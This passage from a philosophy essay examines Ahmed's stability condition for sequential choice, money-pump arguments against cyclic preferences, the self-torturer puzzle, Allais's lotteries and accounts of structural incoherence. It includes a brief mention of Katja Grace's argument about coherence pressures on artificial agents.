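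Gilboa defends the definition as useful. If people want to change their choices when they hear the theory, it makes sense to teach it to them. If they don't, theorists should revise the theory. That gives theorists a good reason to run the test, but it doesn't explain why Ana should be embarrassed.

### Choices as trees

Ahmed starts from Gilboa's idea and tries to supply the missing reason. He looks for a fault that anyone intelligent enough could recognise in her own choices.

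Let X stand for arriving at noon and Y for arriving at three. The set {X, Y} represents a direct choice between them. A *decision tree* is a set whose members are outcomes, other decision trees, or both, and it represents a choice among its members. For example, a choice between two restaurants is a set of two menus, each of which is a set of dishes.

A choice function C says which members of each set the agent is prepared to take if she must take exactly one. C(T) may contain several options, since she may be equally ready to take any of them. Two more pieces of notation are needed:

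- T∗ is the set of all outcomes available at the start of the tree T;
- C∗(T) is the set of outcomes that she could reach by following her own choices through T.

Ahmed's stability condition is that, for every tree T,

C∗(T) ⊆ C(T∗).

The right-hand side is the set of outcomes she would be willing to choose if she were offered every outcome in the tree at once. So the condition requires that she can never end up with an outcome she would have rejected in that choice.

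In Ana's case, each train is a menu with one item. The express is {X} and the local is {Y}, so her choice of train is T = {{X}, {Y}}. The inner brackets distinguish a way of getting an outcome from the outcome itself. Without them, choosing a train would be the same as choosing an arrival time, and C could not have different values for the two choices. The notation also includes the condition that Ana cares only about the outcome, because each train appears in the tree only as the set of outcomes it leads to.

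The violation takes a few steps to derive:

1. Ana prefers noon to three, so C({X, Y}) = {X}.
2. She prefers the local, so C(T) = {{Y}}.
3. Once she is on the local she has nothing left to choose, so C∗(T) = {Y}.
4. Both arrival times were available at the start, so T∗ = {X, Y}, and by step 1, C(T∗) = {X}.
5. {Y} is not a subset of {X}, so Ana violates the condition.

She would also violate it if she preferred noon but was equally ready to take either train. C∗(T) would then be {X, Y}, which includes an arrival at three. But if she didn't mind when she arrived, C(T∗) would be {X, Y}, and she could take either train without violating it.

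Ahmed turns the formal condition into something we could say to the agent. We would tell Ana that she would choose noon over three if offered both arrival times. She could arrive at noon, since the outcome depends only on her own choices, yet those choices will get her in at three. We haven't told her that noon is a good time to arrive or given her any new information about the trains.

### Dinner and wine

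Ana goes wrong in a single choice. When someone makes several choices in a row, the mistake can be harder to see, but the same condition applies.

The diner in the earlier example wants salad but goes to the restaurant that doesn't serve it. Restaurant A offers {egg, ham, tuna} and restaurant B offers {ham, salad, tuna}, so T = {A, B} and T∗ = {egg, ham, salad, tuna}. From all four dishes she would choose only salad, so C(T∗) = {salad}. But she goes to A and orders egg, so C∗(T) = {egg}. Once she has chosen A, she can't order any dish she would have chosen at the start.

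Ahmed also describes a diner who picks at random between restaurants A and B. She orders ham if salad is on the menu and tuna if it isn't. If she could choose from all four dishes, she would be happy with ham or salad but would reject tuna. At B she gets ham, but at A she gets tuna. So she violates the condition even though she may well get a dinner she wanted. She could avoid this by always going to B.

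The next example is harder to fix. When a party guest chooses between two amounts of wine, he always takes the larger. But given a choice of none, one or two glasses, he wants exactly one. The host offers him a glass and, if he accepts it, offers him another. The guest therefore faces the tree T = {z₀, {z₁, z₂}}, where zₙ means ending up with n glasses. If he turns down the first glass, he gets none. If he accepts it, he then has to choose between one glass and two, and he takes two. Either way, he doesn't get the outcome he wanted most, which was exactly one glass.

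| | Would choose from everything available, C(T∗) | Could end up with, C∗(T) |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | noon | three |
| Diner who goes to A | salad | egg |
| Diner who picks at random | ham or salad | ham or tuna |
| Guest who declines the first glass | one glass | no wine |
| Guest who accepts the first glass | one glass | two glasses |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes more generally how a series of choices can serve someone's concerns badly even though each choice seems well suited to them. The guest's second glass fits his usual preference for more wine over less. Unlike Ana, who could solve her problem by buying the other ticket, he can't solve his by changing his answer to the first offer. Neither answer gets him exactly one glass as long as he would go on to take the second.

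### Why a foresighted agent would bind herself

Suppose the host offers, before the party, to serve the guest only one glass. The offer doesn't add any new outcome, since the guest could always have stopped at one. But given how he will choose at the party, accepting is the only way he will get what he wants. If he can see this, he has a reason to accept.

Ahmed proves a general version of this result. He calls a choice function *foresighted* if it takes the agent's own later choices into account in a particular way. At each point she asks which of her options would lead, given what she would go on to choose, only to outcomes that she would take from everything now available. If there are any such options, she takes one of them. In symbols,

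C(T) ⊆ {T′ ∈ T : C∗(T′) ⊆ C(T∗)}

whenever the set on the right is not empty.

If a foresighted agent violates stability, there must be some tree T in which she could reach a bad outcome b, meaning one that she would not have chosen from T∗. Suppose she is offered S = {T, {g}}, where g is a good outcome that she would have chosen from T∗. She can either make her own choices within T or commit to g at the outset.

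Since g was already available in T, the new offer adds no outcomes. So S∗ = T∗, and she would choose the same outcomes from both, including g but not b. Being tied to g can lead only to g, but making her own way through T could lead to b. Foresight therefore requires her to take {g} and reject T, which means she *strictly prefers* being tied to g to following her own choices.

Ulysses, whom Ahmed mentions, is the classic example. He knew that he would steer towards the Sirens if he heard them sing, so he had his crew tie him to the mast.

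Ahmed says informally that such an agent would *pay* to bind herself, but his proof shows only that she would do so if it were free. The guest might accept a free limit of one glass but refuse the same limit if it cost him ten pounds, because the fee creates a new outcome, having one glass and ten pounds less, that was not among those he was choosing from.

It also doesn't apply directly to Ana. A foresighted agent in her position would see that the express leads to noon, the arrival time she would choose of the two, so she would take the express. Ahmed's definition requires an agent to be foresighted in every tree, so no one who meets it can have Ana's inconsistency. The wine guest can be foresighted and still violate stability because neither of his options at the first offer leads to a single glass.

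But the proof uses foresight only once, in the choice between T and {g}, so it still applies if Ana is foresighted only some of the time. Suppose that on Sunday a friend offers her a free ticket for the express, which she would then have to use. Ana knows that if she waits until Monday, she will choose the local. If she is foresighted on Sunday, she will accept the ticket to prevent herself from choosing the local. If she turns down the friend's ticket too, the self-binding result gives her no additional reason to change. Only the simpler point remains, that she is heading for an arrival time she would refuse.

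### If her beliefs are false

Ahmed's trees show where each option really leads, whereas practical inconsistency depends on where the agent *believes* it leads. Suppose the railway has changed the timetable without telling anyone, so that the local now arrives at noon and the express at three. Ana and Ben both prefer to arrive at noon, and both still believe the old timetable. Ana takes the local anyway and arrives at noon, while Ben takes the express and arrives at three.

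If we draw the tree using the real arrival times, Ben violates the stability condition in this choice and Ana doesn't. But this is the wrong way round, since Ben chose sensibly given his beliefs and Ana was lucky.

Ahmed wouldn't call Ben irrational either, because we could talk him out of his choice only by giving him new information. Ahmed's trees are best understood as representing cases where the agent knows where her options lead. When she doesn't, we should draw the tree as she believes it to be. Ben then satisfies the condition, but Ana violates it because she expects the local to get in at three.

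*Reflective Inconsistency*, an entry by Academian and Dixon-Luinenburg on the forum LessWrong, uses a bet to draw a similar distinction. On Tuesday someone pays $5 to win $6 if a fair coin lands heads. On Wednesday she thinks that the bet wasn't worth the risk and that she should have known better. This makes her reflectively inconsistent, even if she won. She is not inconsistent if she only wishes she had kept her money because the coin landed tails. Ana is like the bettor who won but is still inconsistent, while Ben is like the one who only regrets how the coin landed, because he only regrets not knowing about the new timetable.

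Drawing the tree from Ana's beliefs makes the argument fairer, but it then shows only that she *expects* to end up with something she would have refused. So the argument doesn't show that inconsistent people do worse in practice, and some may do better by accident. But Ana can recognise the problem before she sees when her train gets in.

In his appendix, Ahmed covers cases where Ana is unsure when the trains will arrive by treating gambles as the outcomes and keeping the same condition. Suppose again that the express has a 70% chance of arriving at noon. If Ana would choose a guaranteed arrival at three over that gamble if offered the two directly, she can take the local without violating the condition in this choice. The complaint applies only if she would choose the gamble when offered it directly but then turns down the express.

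### If she gives up her preference for noon

Ana might accept the argument and change her mind, saying she has realised that she would rather arrive at three than at noon. C({X, Y}) is then {Y}, and she satisfies the condition by taking the local.

Ahmed's wording makes this reply easy to overlook, because he says the agent *wants* the outcomes she would choose directly, and he criticises her other choices for failing to deliver them. But the condition requires only that her direct choices and her other choices fit together. To persuade Ana to take the express, we also need to give her a reason to keep her preference for noon.

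Gilboa acknowledges that his own test has a similar limit. It can be used to assess a decision that someone has already made, but not to work out what she should do instead. He therefore distinguishes two kinds of rationality. A decision is *subjectively* rational for someone if nobody can convince her that it is wrong. It is *objectively* rational if others can convince her that it is right, whatever she was inclined to do before. He thinks that a reasonable person whose only goal is to live as long as possible could be convinced not to smoke, so not smoking is objectively rational for her. The health effects of mobile phones were still in dispute when he wrote this, so he thought that nobody could convince her to use one or to avoid it.

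If we take Ana's preference for noon as given, we can convince her that the express is right, just as we could convince Gilboa's smoker to stop. If she could also revise that preference, we can convince her only that she should not keep both that preference and her preference for the local.

That is still a substantial result, because by changing her mind about noon, Ana concedes that something had to change, which is all Gilboa's test requires. She also cannot solve the problem just by announcing that she prefers three. If preferences are dispositions to choose, she has given up her preference for noon only if she would now take three when offered both arrival times. If they are judgements, she must actually have changed her view about which time to choose.

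### If she denies that the preference has authority

Ana could more stubbornly keep both preferences and say that they are unrelated. She would choose to arrive at noon if someone offered her a choice of arrival times, but she is choosing a train, and she prefers the local.

Ahmed claims that an agent who violates stability can neither resist his argument nor be indifferent to it. This seems too strong, since on his account Ana's preference for noon over three is only a disposition to choose noon. The local will therefore get her something she would refuse in a direct choice, but she might not mind getting it another way. Similarly, someone might always take the left-hand biscuit from a plate but not mind if her host hands her the other one.

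Ahmed lets the causal theorist dismiss the objection that pressing the psychopath button is unintuitive, and Ana could dismiss stability in the same way. Ahmed would answer that her own ends are at stake, whereas the causal theorist's critic appeals only to other people's intuitions. But Ana denies that, when she chooses a train, arriving at noon is her end.

Her reply makes it hard to say what she cares about. If her preference for noon shows up only when someone offers her arrival times directly, and she is indifferent to the arrival time when she buys a ticket, then she is not knowingly giving up anything she wants by taking the local. But then she doesn't have the combination of attitudes we attributed to her.

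Her reply is even less convincing if her preferences are judgements. She judges that she should choose noon over three. She also believes that she would choose noon by taking the express and three by taking the local, and that no other difference between the trains matters. So she can't point to anything that separates the choice of train from the choice of arrival time.

Ana might answer that she needs no reason for her preference, just as Ahmed thinks Parfit's man needs no reason for not caring about pain on future Tuesdays. But none of that man's other judgements counts against his preference, whereas Ana's judgement about the arrival times counts against hers, because all she would get from taking the local is an arrival at three.

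A weak-willed Ana, unlike this stubborn one, agrees that she should take the express but expects to board the local anyway. Ahmed says that people can be disposed to make choices they see will frustrate their ends. Such people have a reason to suppress or bypass the disposition, and a weak-willed Ana would do well to accept her friend's ticket.

If the stubborn Ana has understood all this and sincerely doesn't mind arriving at three, her behaviour is rational for her by Gilboa's test. She still violates Ahmed's condition, which depends on what she would choose, not on how she feels about it. But Ahmed wanted anyone who violates his condition to have a reason to change that they themselves could appreciate, and it is hard to see what Ana's reason would be if she doesn't mind.

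## How much further consistency does the argument support?

Suppose Ana gives in and takes the express. She now accepts that her choice of train should get her the arrival time she would choose directly. Decision theorists usually also want preferences to be transitive and preferences among gambles to satisfy further axioms. If Ana's reason for changing trains supported these requirements too, she would have committed herself to a large part of decision theory.

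Correcting her original mistake doesn't commit her to any further consistency. Each train led to a single arrival time, and someone in that position can always match her choice of means to her direct choices, however strange those are. The wine guest had a harder problem because one of his options led to a further choice. Any wider requirement therefore has to come from longer series of choices. Under Ahmed's stability condition, an agent making such a series must not end up with an outcome she would have rejected at the start.

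### A stable agent with cyclic preferences

Cleo prefers an apple to a banana, a banana to cherries, and cherries to an apple. If offered all three, she will take the apple or the banana but not the cherries. *Rational choice* uses this pattern to show that cyclic preferences can be stable.

| On offer | Cleo would take |
|---|---|
| Apple, banana, cherries | Apple or banana |
| Apple, banana | Apple |
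| Banana, cherries | Banana |
| Apple, cherries | Cherries |

To expose an inconsistency in Cleo's choices, we could put the fruit into bowls and have her pick a bowl, then a fruit from it. Together, the bowls must contain everything on offer and nothing else, though the same kind of fruit can go into more than one bowl. Ahmed calls such a collection of menus (here, bowls) a perfect cover. This works only if *every* bowl could leave her with a fruit she would have rejected in a direct choice. Otherwise, she can pick a bowl that avoids this.

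When all three fruits are on offer, only cherries would be a bad result. But we have to put the banana somewhere:

- from a bowl with only a banana, she takes the banana;
- from a bowl with an apple and a banana, she takes the apple;
- from a bowl with a banana and cherries, she takes the banana;
- from a bowl with all three, she takes the apple or the banana.

So any bowl with a banana in it is safe. If only an apple and a banana are on offer, the apple is the only good result, and she takes it from any bowl that contains it. The same is true of the banana when the only alternative is cherries, and of the cherries when the only alternative is an apple.

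In a longer series of choices, Cleo can treat each branch as a bowl containing every fruit it could lead to. At least one branch passes the test, so she takes one that does and repeats the test on the choices that remain. Ahmed proves by induction that this works for any finite tree.

Stability still limits what she can choose from all three fruits if she has this cycle. Suppose she would take only the apple. We could offer her one bowl with an apple and cherries and another with just a banana. She would choose the cherries from the first bowl, so she would end up with cherries or a banana, and she wanted neither. The same problem arises if she would take only the banana or only the cherries, so a stable person with this cycle must be content with at least two of the three fruits.

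### Alpha and beta

Cleo violates a condition called α, which requires that someone who would take an option from a menu would still take it after other options are removed. Cleo would take the banana when all three fruits are available, but not once the cherries are gone.

A companion condition, β, requires that if someone would take either of two options from a menu, then when more options are added she must find both acceptable or neither. Someone who satisfies both α and β chooses as though she had a single ranking of all the outcomes, possibly with ties, and always took the highest one available.

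Ahmed's example of a reasonable violation of β comes from a puzzle of Joseph Horton's. Two children are about to be crushed by a collapsing building. You can save one or both, but either way you will lose the use of your arms. Many people think you may do nothing, since the sacrifice is so great. They also think that if you could save only one child, you may either save that child or do nothing. But if you can save both with the same sacrifice, it seems wrong to save just one. Someone who is willing to do whatever is permissible therefore violates β. Her choices can still be stable, because whenever she can save both children, she either saves both or does nothing, and she accepts either.

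Stability even permits some patterns that violate both conditions. Anyone whose direct choices satisfy both can choose stably, but satisfying only one doesn't guarantee this. Stability does require a weaker condition, γ, under which anyone who would take the same option from each of several menus must also be willing to take it from the combined menu. The wine guest violates γ because he takes two glasses when the only alternative is one, and also when the only alternative is none, but not when he can have none, one or two.

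It is odd to turn down a banana because cherries are no longer available. Ahmed answers that Cleo always gets something she would have accepted at the start, so we can't show her that anything has gone wrong. This is convincing if her preference for the apple is just a disposition to take it when the banana is the only alternative. But if she judges that apples are better than bananas whatever else is available, she has a reason to regret taking a banana when she could have had an apple.

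Wlodek Rabinowicz takes preferences to be judgements, but only about what would be worth choosing between two options if they were the only ones. In *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000) he calls a cycle *benign* if the agent can still find something worth choosing from the whole set, and *vicious* if she can't. Cleo's cycle is benign on this definition.

### The professor and the dean

The traditional objection to cyclic preferences is that other people can exploit anyone who has them. Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) opens with an example set in 1955. A university has offered someone a full professorship at $5,000. She would rather be an assistant professor at $6,000, which pays much more. She would rather be an associate professor at $5,500 than an assistant, because it is more prestigious and pays only a little less. But she would rather be a full professor than an associate,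 for the same reason. The dean charges her $20 for each switch. After three switches she is a full professor again and has lost $60.

This works only if she doesn't foresee the later offers. Suppose she knows that the dean will make up to three offers and will stop as soon as she refuses one. She can then reason backwards from the last offer, which is called *backward induction*. She would accept the third offer, so accepting the second would eventually leave her a full professor with $60 less. She would rather stay an assistant professor, so she would refuse the second offer. She therefore switches only once and ends up with a job she prefers to the one she started with.

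Rabinowicz found a way round this. In his version the exploiter is persistent. If the professor refuses an offer, the dean makes the same offer again the next day, for three days in all. What she ends up with depends only on how many offers she accepts:

| Offers accepted | Final position |
|---|---|
| None | Full professor |
| One | Assistant professor, $20 poorer |
| Two | Associate professor, $40 poorer |
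| Three | Full professor, $60 poorer |

Assume that these payments are too small to change her preferences between jobs. She then prefers each position after the first to the one above it. On the last day she will accept whatever the dean offers. Knowing this, she sees on the second day that refusing would only mean one fewer switch in the end, so she accepts then too. On the first day she foresees two later switches whatever she does, so accepting will give her three in total and refusing will give her two. She prefers the result of three, so she accepts and loses $60, even though she knew the whole scheme in advance.

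Ahmed thinks that, contrary to this argument, the professor's cyclic preferences among jobs only partly explain her loss. She loses money only because she also prefers certain *branches*, such as accepting on Monday over refusing on Monday. Nor is it enough that she prefers being a full professor for free to what she gets; we need to know that she would have rejected the final result in a choice among all four.

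Suppose she would reject being a full professor with $60 less, but would accept any of the other three positions. She can then reason in a way that Ahmed calls *holistic*. On Monday she notices that she can reach the one bad result only by accepting every offer, so she refuses the first one. She may then accept the next two and finish as an associate professor with $40 less, which she would have accepted at the start.

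A stable agent can have cyclic preferences only if she is fairly easy to please, and she can't be much choosier than this. If she would also reject the assistant professorship from the original four positions, we could restrict her options to two of them in either of two ways. Given a full professorship with $60 less or an associate professorship with $40 less, she would take the full professorship. Given a full professorship with no deduction or an assistant professorship with $20 less, she would take the assistant professorship. In both cases she would end up with a position she would reject from the original four.

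### Is backward induction required?

Gustafsson defends the money pump by arguing that backward induction isn't optional. In *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020) take seriously a well-known objection to backward induction. It assumes that an agent would keep trusting herself to choose rationally even after choosing irrationally, which seems implausible.

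They reply with a series of choices in which taking the recommended option ends the series. In the professor's case, the dean could first offer to leave her alone for $20. If she refuses, he offers to make her an associate professor for free, and if she refuses that, he offers to make her an assistant professor for free. At the third offer, she would take the assistant professorship over her full professorship. So at the second offer she is effectively choosing between associate and assistant, and she would take the associate professorship. At the first offer she is effectively choosing between being a full professor with $20 less and being an associate professor, so she pays the $20, even though she could have kept her job for free by refusing all three offers.

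Gustafsson supports each step with a proof by contradiction. Suppose the professor could reach the last offer without making a mistake. She would then have no reason to distrust herself, and at the second offer she could predict that she would end up as an assistant if she refused. Refusing would therefore be a mistake, which contradicts the supposition. Similar reasoning shows that refusing the first offer would be a mistake. The argument does not assume that she would trust herself after making a mistake.

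A holistic reasoner would still refuse the first offer. She would accept any of the three jobs if it were free, and refusing guarantees her one of them. Both sides ignore the past and consider only what she can still reach, but they disagree about whether an option she could reach, but knows she won't take, should affect her choice. At the second offer, she could still keep the full professorship. Gustafsson ignores that option because she would go on to give it up, and treats the choice as one between the associate and assistant jobs. Ahmed asks what we could say to someone who doesn't ignore it. He adds that α and β make the two methods indistinguishable in practice, which may be why backward induction seems so obvious to people who already accept both conditions.

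Gustafsson also constructs a money pump against self-regulation, his name for a policy very similar to Ahmed's. Suppose the professor holds a lottery ticket that gives her an equal chance of each of the three jobs. For $20 now, the dean will leave her alone. If she refuses, he will wait for the draw and then offer to switch her job for one she prefers, at a price of $40. Whichever job she had drawn, she would accept the switch. So if she refuses to pay the $20, she will still have an equal chance of each job, but she will be $40 poorer. Paying the $20 seems better, although she could have kept the ticket and paid nothing by refusing both offers.

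She might reply that refusing and then switching is better than keeping the ticket, because whichever job she draws, she ends up with one she prefers, even after paying $40. But the plan leaves her with the same chance of getting each job as the ticket does, and $40 less. When preferences are cyclic, comparing gambles draw by draw can give the opposite answer to comparing them by their chances, and Gustafsson's argument assumes the second method. That assumption is very hard to reject if she cares only about her job and her money. Ahmed hasn't shown that cyclic preferences can remain stable once chance is involved, and he mentions that extending his argument may bring unforeseen difficulties.

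### Does exploitation show irrationality?

Although Rabinowicz discovered the persistent money pump, he doesn't think it shows that cyclic preferences are irrational. We can judge preferences by how well they serve the agent, but also by whether she has good grounds for them, and cycles can arise naturally. In an example of George Schumm's, someone chooses among three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each containing a red, a blue and a green ball. She can't tell very similar shades apart. She prefers one box to another if one of its balls is a noticeably nicer shade and the other two look the same to her as their counterparts. If the first box looks nicer than the second only in its red ball, the second nicer than the third only in its blue ball, and the third nicer than the first only in its green ball, her preferences form a cycle.

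Rabinowicz also compares cyclic preferences to an agent's justified distrust of her future opinions. Someone who expects to be brainwashed should not defer to what she will believe afterwards. A persistent bookmaker can exploit the difference between her present and future beliefs, but that difference doesn't make her irrational. He admits that the comparison is imperfect, because a person with cyclic preferences doesn't expect her judgement to get worse. The professor has all her preferences at once, which makes it harder to blame a later self.

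In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), Katja Grace considers whether artificial agents that notice such problems will fix them. Rohin Shah had objected that any behaviour is consistent with maximising some utility function, since even a creature that just twitches on the ground might want exactly those twitches. Grace replies that coherence depends on the preferences and beliefs an agent actually has, not those an observer could invent for it. In one of her examples, a software assistant agrees to a $5 gym membership, upgrades to a $7 one with morning classes, and then accepts $1 off for going only in the evenings. If it really just wants a good membership and more money, it has an incentive to become more consistent, even if some other set of preferences would make its choices consistent. Grace doesn't claim that the incentive is strong, since people remain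 inconsistent about Allais's lotteries, and she is unsure whether an incoherent agent should always want to reform by its own standards.

### Hammond's stronger condition

Peter Hammond's *consequentialism* has a similar motivation to stability but demands more. He thinks that if an agent cares only about outcomes, the shape of the tree shouldn't matter to what she could end up with. In the notation used earlier, he requires

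C∗(T) = C(T∗),

whereas Ahmed requires only C∗(T) ⊆ C(T∗). For Hammond, an agent's choices must be able to lead to *every* outcome she would accept in a direct choice, and to no others.

This difference is enough to recover α and β. Suppose Cleo can choose between one bowl with an apple and a banana and another with only cherries. She would accept an apple or a banana from the whole set, so Hammond requires that her choices could lead to either. But only the first bowl has a banana, and she always takes the apple from that bowl. To meet Hammond's requirement, she would have to be willing to take the banana from it, as α requires. In general, if an acceptable outcome can be reached only through one menu, she must be willing to enter that menu and take that outcome. Anything else she would take from the menu then becomes a possible result, so it must also be acceptable from the whole set, which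 gives β. Stability doesn't imply α or β because it requires only that she get *something* acceptable.

Ahmed argues that nobody has a reason to care about the difference between Hammond's condition and his own. For example, a search committee wants to appoint a suitable candidate, and all three applicants are suitable. The human resources department insists on eliminating them one at a time. The committee first eliminates whoever comes last alphabetically, then picks at random between the other two. It violates Hammond's condition because it would have been happy to appoint any of the three, but its procedure rules out the applicant it eliminated first. It satisfies Ahmed's because both remaining candidates are suitable.

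If the committee cares only about suitability, it has got what it wanted, though the third candidate may well complain that this is unfair. Eliminating him is consistent with judging him suitable, because the committee needed to avoid unsuitable people but did not need to keep every suitable one under consideration. If it also cared about fairness, we would have to include fairness in the outcomes, as we did for the parent with one toy. Ahmed seems right that Hammond's condition goes beyond what caring about outcomes requires.

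### The self-torturer

Warren Quinn's puzzle of the self-torturer (1990) shows why the weaker condition might matter. In Ahmed's version, a man wears a device that can cause him pain. Once a week for 100 weeks, he may turn it up by one step in return for $10,000. He can't feel the difference between one step and the next, but he can never turn it down. Each week the money seems worth it, so he ends up with a million dollars but in constant agony.

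It seems natural that he would prefer the higher of any two adjacent settings but would not take the highest if offered all 101. Anyone with both of these tastes violates α. If he would accept setting 30 from the full range, for example, α requires that he also be willing to accept it when the only alternative is 31, but he always prefers 31. On the usual view, then, his tastes are irrational from the beginning.

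On Ahmed's account, the man can keep both tastes but must give up his willingness to turn up the device *every* week, which would look rational only if he had to use backward induction. To show that a stable pattern exists, Ahmed supposes that the man prefers the lower of any two settings at least two steps apart, and would accept any setting but the highest when choosing among three or more. With these tastes, he can satisfy stability by refusing a single increase. The pattern is very lenient, however, since it would let him stop at setting 99, with $990,000 and very nearly as much pain as at the highest setting. Stability requires him to stop at a setting he would have accepted at the start, but doesn't determine which settings he should accept.

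Chrisoula Andreou's *Choosing Well* (2023) offers more guidance. According to Thoma (2024), in *Preferences*, Andreou thinks that we sort options into categories such as "terrible", "good" and "great", as well as comparing them with each other. The boundaries are vague, so no single step clearly takes the self-torturer from a good setting to a merely okay one, but 100 steps clearly take him from good to terrible. Andreou holds that rationality applies to the whole series of choices, and that the self-torturer should not end up in a worse category than he could have reached, so he must at some point turn down a step he prefers.

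Thoma agrees that we should judge the whole series, but doubts that we need the categories. She suggests a rule that uses only preferences. One option *covers* another if the agent prefers it to the other and it beats everything the other beats. The rule is that the agent should never knowingly end up with an option that another available option covers. For example, a modest amount of pain and a fair amount of money should cover a million dollars and agony, and being a full professor for free covers being a full professor with $60 less.

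Thoma also thinks that preferences are fallible summaries of what someone cares about, such as having less pain and more money. If someone preferred a job with $60 less to the same job without the loss, she would be making a mistake, and acting on that preference wouldn't serve her ends. This fits the self-torturer well, because his reason to stop is that he minds the pain, and he would mind it even if he had never considered all 101 settings together.

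### Choosing between gambles

Stability constrains choices between known outcomes surprisingly little, but when chance is involved, it supports a version of the independence axiom, which many people find much less obvious than transitivity. Roughly, the axiom requires that a preference between two gambles not depend on a part they share.

Ahmed's argument applies neatly to Allais's lotteries. Suppose someone will draw one of 100 tickets. If she draws one of the first 89, she gets a fixed prize. If she draws one of the last 11, she can choose between $1 million and a gamble with a 10 in 11 chance of $5 million. Her possible plans are:

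| Plan | First 89 tickets | Last 11 tickets |
|---|---|---|
| f | $1 million | $1 million |
| g | $1 million | The gamble |
| h | Nothing | $1 million |
| k | Nothing | The gamble |

In these terms, the usual preferences are for f over g and for k over h. Consider two games. In the first, the 89 tickets pay $1 million, so she is choosing between f and g. In the second, they pay nothing, so she is choosing between h and k. Now suppose that she draws one of the last 11 tickets:

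1. In both games she then faces the same choice, between $1 million and the gamble.
2. If she would take the $1 million, the second game gives her h, although she would have chosen k at the start.
3. If she would take the gamble, the first game gives her g, although she would have chosen f at the start.

Either way, she violates stability in one of the games. The cautious agent from the earlier illustration of Buchak's rule is an example. Before the draw, she prefers f to g. But once she has drawn one of the last 11 tickets, the gamble is worth (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.65, and the $1 million is worth only 1, so she takes the gamble and ends up with g. Her preferences satisfy both kinds of dominance, so stability requires more than dominance here.

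The result depends on Step 1. Ahmed describes a point in a tree by what the agent can still get and what she knows, and a choice function has one value for each point so described, so the choice there can't depend on what the other 89 tickets would have paid. Gustafsson relies on a similar assumption when he argues against Allais's preferences and against those in Daniel Ellsberg's urn example. The urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The yellow balls correspond to the 89 tickets.

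Someone could reject the assumption because she cares about what might have been. If gambling away a guaranteed million dollars would feel much worse to her than gambling away a million she was lucky to be offered, then the two choices have different outcomes and she can treat them differently. The parent who has tossed a coin for the toy also cares about chances that are now in the past. Someone who cares only about the money can't use this defence.

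Such a person might still be *resolute*, settling on a plan at the start and sticking to it. She would take the $1 million in the first game and the gamble in the second. Edward McClennen recommends this policy, and it would give her the plan she wanted both times. Rabinowicz regards resoluteness as useful self-control but not a requirement of rationality, since what it is rational to do now depends on one's present beliefs and values. In Ahmed's framework, such a resolute agent doesn't have a choice function, because she chooses differently at what the framework counts as the same point. So the argument for independence works against people who care only about what they can still get and decide on that basis when the time comes. Ahmed finds it odd that stability requires something so close to independence but apparently allows cyclic preferences.

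Ahmed also uses stability against causal decision theory. In a case adapted from Jack Spencer and Ian Wells, an agent can take box A, box B or an envelope containing $40. A reliable predictor has put $100 in one of the boxes. If he expected her to take A, he put it in B, and if he expected her to take B, he put it in A. If he expected her to take the envelope, he tossed a coin. Whatever she thinks he did, at least one box has at least a 50% chance of containing the $100. Its expected value is therefore at least $50, so under causal decision theory she should take a box. But if she can commit herself to the envelope beforehand, the theory implies that she should, since she can foresee that she would otherwise probably pick the empty box. She would then be binding herself to an outcome she would reject in a direct choice, which violates stability. Ahmed adds that there is much more to say,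 because the contents of the boxes are uncertain and his basic condition covers only choices without relevant uncertainty.

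## Can anyone hold the combination with full awareness?

So far we have assumed that Ana has the conflicting attitudes and asked why she should give one up. Some philosophers doubt that she could keep them once she had noticed them all. They think part of preferring noon to three is leaning towards whatever one believes will bring noon about. If they are right, the stubborn Ana, who keeps both preferences and calls them unrelated, has probably misdescribed herself.

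### Worsnip's transparency test

In *What is (in)coherence?*, Worsnip proposes a general definition on which attitudes are incoherent if anyone who holds them together is disposed to give up at least one of them under *full transparency*, and this disposition is part of what it is to have those attitudes. Full transparency means the person knows and consciously believes that she has each attitude, without self-deception or a divided mind. She need not realise that the attitudes break any rule.

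An example from Fink's *What (in)coherence is not* shows why the disposition has to belong to the attitudes themselves. Someone who is scared of becoming obese notices that she intends to eat both sugar and butter, and she drops one of the intentions because of her fear. Other people could happily keep both.

Worsnip's example of incoherent preferences is a philosopher planning his Saturday. He would rather work on his article than volunteer at a homeless shelter, and he would rather volunteer than rewatch a television series, because choosing television over the shelter seems callous. But he is tired, so he would rather watch television than write. He can have all three preferences as long as he compares only two options at a time. If he declared all three at once, Worsnip thinks, it would sound like a joke. He would feel pressure to change something, and if he didn't, they would only be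 desires, each counting for something, rather than preferences all things considered.

Ana's combination is a little different, but the test extends to it easily:

1. On Sunday Ana thinks only about arrival times and prefers noon. On Monday she thinks only about trains and prefers the local. She knows the timetable but never puts all this together, so she really does have the whole combination.
2. Now all of it becomes transparent to her. She is aware that she prefers noon, that she believes the express gets in at noon and the local at three, that she cares about nothing else, and that she prefers the local.
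3. She should feel some pressure to revise. She might switch to the express, decide that she would rather arrive at three, start to doubt the timetable, or realise that she likes something about the local.
4. If she feels no pressure at all and could go on like this indefinitely, she lacks at least one of the attitudes. Most likely she has some desire to arrive at noon but doesn't prefer it all things considered.

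One could object that step 4 is armchair psychology, since someone could report all of Ana's attitudes and feel content. Worsnip answers that any theory of what a belief or an intention is will imply that some people misreport their own. He also expects that anyone who can easily imagine a fully aware person with a given combination of attitudes will doubt that the combination is incoherent. The first answer is fair, but the second makes his account very hard to refute, because he can treat every apparent counterexample as either a misreport or a coherent combination.

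His account is most plausible if preferences are judgements. Ana would then have to judge that noon is the time to choose, that only the express will get her there at noon, that nothing else matters, and that the local is the train to choose. It is hard to imagine her thinking all of that at once without wavering. But someone can know about a disposition to choose and still keep it, as when she learns that she always turns left when she leaves a lift and carries on doing it. If Ana's preferences are just dispositions to pick noon when offered times and to pick the local when offered trains, she could know about both without either changing. Her preferences would then pass Worsnip's test but still violate Ahmed's stability condition.

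### Attitudes that cannot all succeed

In *The Essence of Structural Irrationality*, Julian Fink (2023) gives a different account of the fault. On his account, attitudes are incoherent when it is impossible to hold them all and have them all succeed. A belief succeeds only if it is true, and an intention only if the person does what she intends. Two contradictory beliefs can't both be true, so at least one must fail, whether or not a person is psychologically able to keep both.

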